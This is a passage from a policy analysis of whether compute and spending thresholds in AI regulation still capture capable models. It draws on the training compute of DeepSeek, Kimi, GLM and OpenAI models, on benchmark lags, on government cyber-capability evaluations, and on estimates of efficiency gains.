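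Ball and Ramakrishnan address two objections to a spending test. The first is that a company might divide its spending among several firms to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related firms as one. The second, that the test would cover too little, is harder to answer. If dangerous capabilities spread widely, models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and the developers of those models might spend far too little to be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. For everyone else, they admit they have no very good answer, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

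A spending test works well for models like o3-mini, because OpenAI would have duties however little compute one of its models used. It does much less about an efficient model from a small company, which was the case that made V3 famous. Bommasani and colleagues had used DeepSeek to warn against size tests for this reason, although they meant ordinary measures of company size, not spending on AI.

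It is unclear whether a $1 billion test would have covered DeepSeek. V3's final training run cost about 0.5 per cent of that. If Patel and colleagues are right that the servers DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer cost $1.6 billion, the answer would depend on when the companies bought them and how much of the cost counted as AI research. An American regulator would have to work that out from the accounts of two private Chinese companies.

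## Whether capable models stayed below the thresholds

Nearly two years of releases after V3 tested both sides' predictions. Critics of compute thresholds had expected a growing number of capable models to fall below them. Defenders had expected the strongest models to keep coming from the largest training runs, which would give regulators some warning before smaller developers caught up.

### Open models after V3

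Open models are the easiest to check, because their developers publish the weights and often describe the training. Where the table below lists both parameters and tokens, the compute figure is based on the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. Epoch AI estimated the compute totals for DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, another Chinese company, makes GLM.

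| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below both thresholds |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 37 billion | – | 4.2 × 10^24 | Below both |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | – | – | 4.4 × 10^24 | Below both |
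| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | – | – | 5.8 × 10^24 | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Almost exactly at 10^25, far below 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | – | Above 10^25 if trained on more than 16 trillion tokens | Probably between the two |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 8 or 16 billion | – | Below 10^25 unless trained on more than 100 trillion tokens | Probably below both |

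Later open models also stayed below the thresholds. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's technical report, K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them per token, so its main training run took slightly less compute than V3's. For the next half-year, the leading open models each used between about 3 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. These included American as well as Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

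DeepSeek's next flagship, V4-Pro, used far more compute than V3. Applying the rule of six to the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) puts its main run at 97 per cent of the EU threshold. The rule leaves out some operations, so a full count could put the run over the threshold. V3's engineers counted about an eighth more operations per token than the rule gives, but the gap may differ for V4, which uses a different kind of attention.

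EU rules also count post-training. DeepSeek fine-tuned specialist models for different subjects and improved them with reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them. R1's post-training took about 5 per cent of V3's chip time. If V4-Pro's post-training took the same share, its total would be about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro probably crossed the threshold under the EU's counting method, but a law that counted only the main run might not have covered it. NVIDIA lists an updated V4-Pro from August 2026, and any further training of the same model would add to the total.

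Kimi K3 is probably above 10^25 as well. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model of that size. K3 would have passed the EU threshold with only slightly more training text than K2, and both V4 models were trained on about twice as much text as K2. K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

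The largest open models therefore grew until they reached the EU threshold, which one would not have expected from the efficiency objection alone. Their developers had used better methods to build stronger models as well as ones that needed less compute, the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues described.

DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) that the base model of V4.1-Flash performed on par with V4-Pro's, with 8 or 16 billion active parameters instead of 49 billion. If it was trained on as much text as V4-Pro, it took between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a sixth to a third as much. The EU's presumption would then probably cover V4-Pro but not V4.1-Flash, which came out five months later with an equally good base model. Hooker had warned of something close to this. However, the comparison relies on DeepSeek's internal tests and covers the models before post-training,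 and V4.1-Flash's performance is partly due to better training text.

Training compute doesn't always shrink in proportion to model size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training tokens per active parameter in open models have grown about threefold a year since 2022. V4-Flash has about a third of V3's active parameters, but its main training run used three-quarters as much compute.

### How far behind the leading models they were

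Open models kept pace with the leading models but stayed a few months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models trailed the leading models by about three months on average, or 7 points. In the first five months of 2026, it found that they trailed the leading closed models by four months, or 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

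In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American model capabilities that year. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell short of that on Epoch AI's index, scoring 146.5 in December, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.7 ten days later. V3.2's score was closest to those of American models from the spring and early summer. Heim did not think a match would matter much, because the United States had about ten times China's total compute and could deploy far more AI systems.

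The lag of open models can differ from the lag of models below a threshold, but the two are close for the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Every open model in the table was far below that threshold, or very probably was, so the best model below it was at least as good as the best open model. It trailed the leaders by about four months, or by less if a closed model below the threshold was better.

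Kimi K2.5 is the clearest case of a capable model below the EU threshold. Its training used 58 per cent of 10^25 FLOP, and it scored 148.2 in January 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 when OpenAI released it less than six months earlier, and the margins of error overlap. A developer could therefore stay well below the EU threshold and still come close to the previous summer's leading model.

These scores measure general ability. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one of the dangers that lawmakers had named, cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two open models with earlier closed ones in two ways:

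- **Separate skills.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking a cipher. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.
- **Whole attacks.** The models tried to work through a simulated company network in 32 steps, which AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model at such tasks.

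AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. V4-Pro's results are the most relevant to the EU threshold because its training compute was almost exactly 10^25 FLOP. Its results differ considerably between the two tests. A model can do well on many separate techniques and still fail partway through a long attack.

AISI cautioned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests. It had not tried hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and AISI gave less weight to the results from whole attacks because it had fewer of them. It also warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps it had seen in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April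 2026.

Later tests give reason to take that warning seriously. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, which, according to The Decoder, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on its own cyber index. The institutes and Epoch AI used different tests, so these results don't prove the gap had widened again, but they give little support to the idea that it was steadily closing.

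A model several months behind the leaders can still be dangerous. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model was about half a year behind the leaders, and anyone could download it. Regulators and software companies had some time to prepare after the first closed models reached that level, but a threshold that identified only those models would not have restricted GLM-5.3.

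V4-Pro's lower running costs also weaken the protection that a lag offers. AISI estimated that one long attack attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts cannot make up for every missing skill, but they help when the attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, as Ord argued about compute spent at the time of use.

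### What the EU threshold covered

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers enough models. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly announced models at or above it, from about a dozen developers, in a list that ends around mid-2025. It thought another 22 were below the threshold but could not rule them out. Erben and colleagues had wanted the EU to concentrate on 10 to 20 models.

Many of the models covered by the presumption were also no longer among the best. The original version of GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores about 126 on Epoch AI's index. The May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142 but took an estimated 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth as much, so the presumption does not cover it.

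Some of the missed models were probably American and closed. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, including o4-mini, were likely below 10^25 because of their size. On Epoch's index, o4-mini scores 146.9, practically the same as the full-size o3 at 147.3. OpenAI released both models on the same day, and o3 was probably above the threshold.

How much weight the list can bear depends on how Epoch AI arrived at each figure. It rates only 9 of the 33 entries as high-precision and 10 as speculative. Where a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often worked backwards from benchmark results:

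1. It collected scores for models whose training compute was known, leaving out those less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 models.
2. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating compute to score.
3. It read off the compute that would correspond to the unknown model's score.
4. It took the middle value across the benchmarks.

When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models with known totals, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, which had used 1.0 × 10^24. Because the method overestimates compute for unusually efficient models, a regulator could not rely on benchmark scores to show that a developer had crossed the threshold, though they would still be a good reason to look more closely.

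Only two of the 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimated training compute above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The estimate for Opus 4 is speculative, with a likely range that starts at half the threshold. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027, but it counts only notable, publicly announced models, so the true number could be higher.

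### Whether the largest runs still produced the best models

OpenAI's releases in 2025 cast doubt on the defenders' expectation. Epoch AI puts the training compute of GPT-4.5, released in February, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and that of GPT-5, released in August, at 6.6 × 10^25. If OpenAI had increased its compute fourfold a year, GPT-5 would have used nearly twice as much as GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 may well have taken less compute than GPT-4.5. The figure for GPT-4.5 is based on its benchmark scores and the one for GPT-5 is speculative, so the small difference between them is not meaningful. Elsewhere in its list, Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok-3 as a "next-generation" model in terms of compute and puts Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-4.5 was anywhere near that scale, OpenAI used considerably less compute for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI considers better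 than GPT-4.5.

At an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, would not have been a frontier model under California's definition, while GPT-4.5 might have been. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure, because GPT-5 would cross the threshold if the estimate were too low by a factor of only 1.5. But the definition may have excluded one of the strongest models in the world, from one of the companies the law was most clearly meant to cover.

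Grok 4 supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, about eight times the figure for GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored 147.4, slightly below GPT-5. The scores are too close to show that GPT-5 was better, but xAI evidently did not gain a clear lead by using eight times the compute.

Compute still made a large difference between models built with the same methods. DeepSeek gave V4-Pro about four times the training compute of V4-Flash and tested both base models in the same way. V4-Pro scored 55.2 per cent on a test of short factual questions, compared with 30.1 for V4-Flash, and 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 68.3. It did only slightly better on school-level mathematics, and worse on one Chinese mathematics test. A regulator could reasonably expect the larger of two models from one developer to be more capable overall,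 but compute is a much less reliable way to rank models from different developers.

It is impossible to tell from public figures whether the largest training runs produced the best models of 2026. Epoch AI's table, published in May, has no compute estimates for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The European Commission may know more, because providers have to notify it when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can calculate V4-Pro's compute to within a few per cent of the main run, but they can't tell whether the leading American models are above or below 10^26 FLOP.

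### How fast the compute requirement fell

The models since V3 also allow some rough checks on Ho and colleagues' estimate that efficiency grows about 2.7-fold a year. For example, Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts K3's overall scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times that of K2, released a year earlier. If the figure refers to the compute needed for a given performance, it is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

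DeepSeek's models suggest a slightly higher yearly saving in compute. V4-Flash took about 60 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for V3.2, and its base model scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks. That is a 1.7-fold saving in about five months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But V3.2 has the same number of parameters as V3 and may reuse much of V3's training. If so, the methods compared are up to sixteen months apart and the yearly saving was much smaller, though V4-Flash was also the better model.

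Compute needs seem to have fallen far faster between V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash. If DeepSeek trained both on the same amount of text, it cut the compute needed for the same base performance three- to sixfold in five months. At that rate, the cut over a full year would be about 15- to 80-fold. If it trained V4.1-Flash on twice as much text as V4-Pro, the five-month factor would be half as large.

Using the erosion formula, each rate implies a different time before a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP needs only 10^24:

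| Basis | Yearly gain | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's figure for K3 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues' central estimate | 2.7 times | 2.3 years |
| V4-Flash compared with V3.2 | about 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| High end of Ho and colleagues' interval | 6.3 times | 15 months |
| V4.1-Flash compared with V4-Pro, with equal training text | about 15 to 80 times | 6 to 10 months |

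The last row extends a single comparison over a year, which is a poor basis for a forecast. A developer may make one large efficiency gain and then nothing comparable for some time. And if gains depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found, a gain seen between two large models may not be available to someone training a small one.

Comparisons between companies show even larger differences in compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six and a half months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with about one eighty-sixth of the estimated compute. Moonshot's methods obviously had not improved that much in half a year. As with V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, part of the difference must come from how much compute the first company was willing to use, and some may come from errors in a speculative estimate. Later companies can also learn from published methods and from the outputs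 of leading models.

Such comparisons mix too many causes to explain technical progress well, but they are closer to what a regulator needs. A regulator who wants to catch every model with a given capability needs to know how soon anyone can reach that capability from below the threshold, by whatever means. The slower rates, which describe steady improvement in methods, may give a regulator too much confidence in a fixed threshold.

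### Whether better methods need large training runs

Defenders of fixed thresholds could hope that discovering more efficient methods takes the large amounts of compute that regulators watch, so that companies with enormous clusters would usually find them first. Barnett examined this using the 36 innovations catalogued from Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were built on. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used in all the experiments in the original research paper and estimated the speed of the chips.

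Most of the totals were tiny compared with a legal threshold. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, or one part in 250,000 of 10^25, on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations even under either a cap at the training compute of GPT-2, a model from 2019, or a limit of eight H100 chips. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls were unlikely to slow it in rival countries either.

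The study probably understates how much compute the research required. It counts only experiments reported in the papers, not failed attempts, and a method that works in a small model often needs compute-heavy testing in a large one. It also leaves out post-training and anything closed companies discovered but kept secret. DeepSeek may have had far more chips for experiments than it used for V3's final run.

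The compute used to develop new methods is also rising. Barnett found that it grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that needed almost none. If that continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. Most universities could not afford this research, but a company of DeepSeek's size could, and the whole project would use a tenth of the compute at which the EU's presumption begins.

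Barnett thinks strict limits could push researchers towards methods that need less compute, which would help developers build capable models below a threshold. Brookings made a similar argument about export controls.
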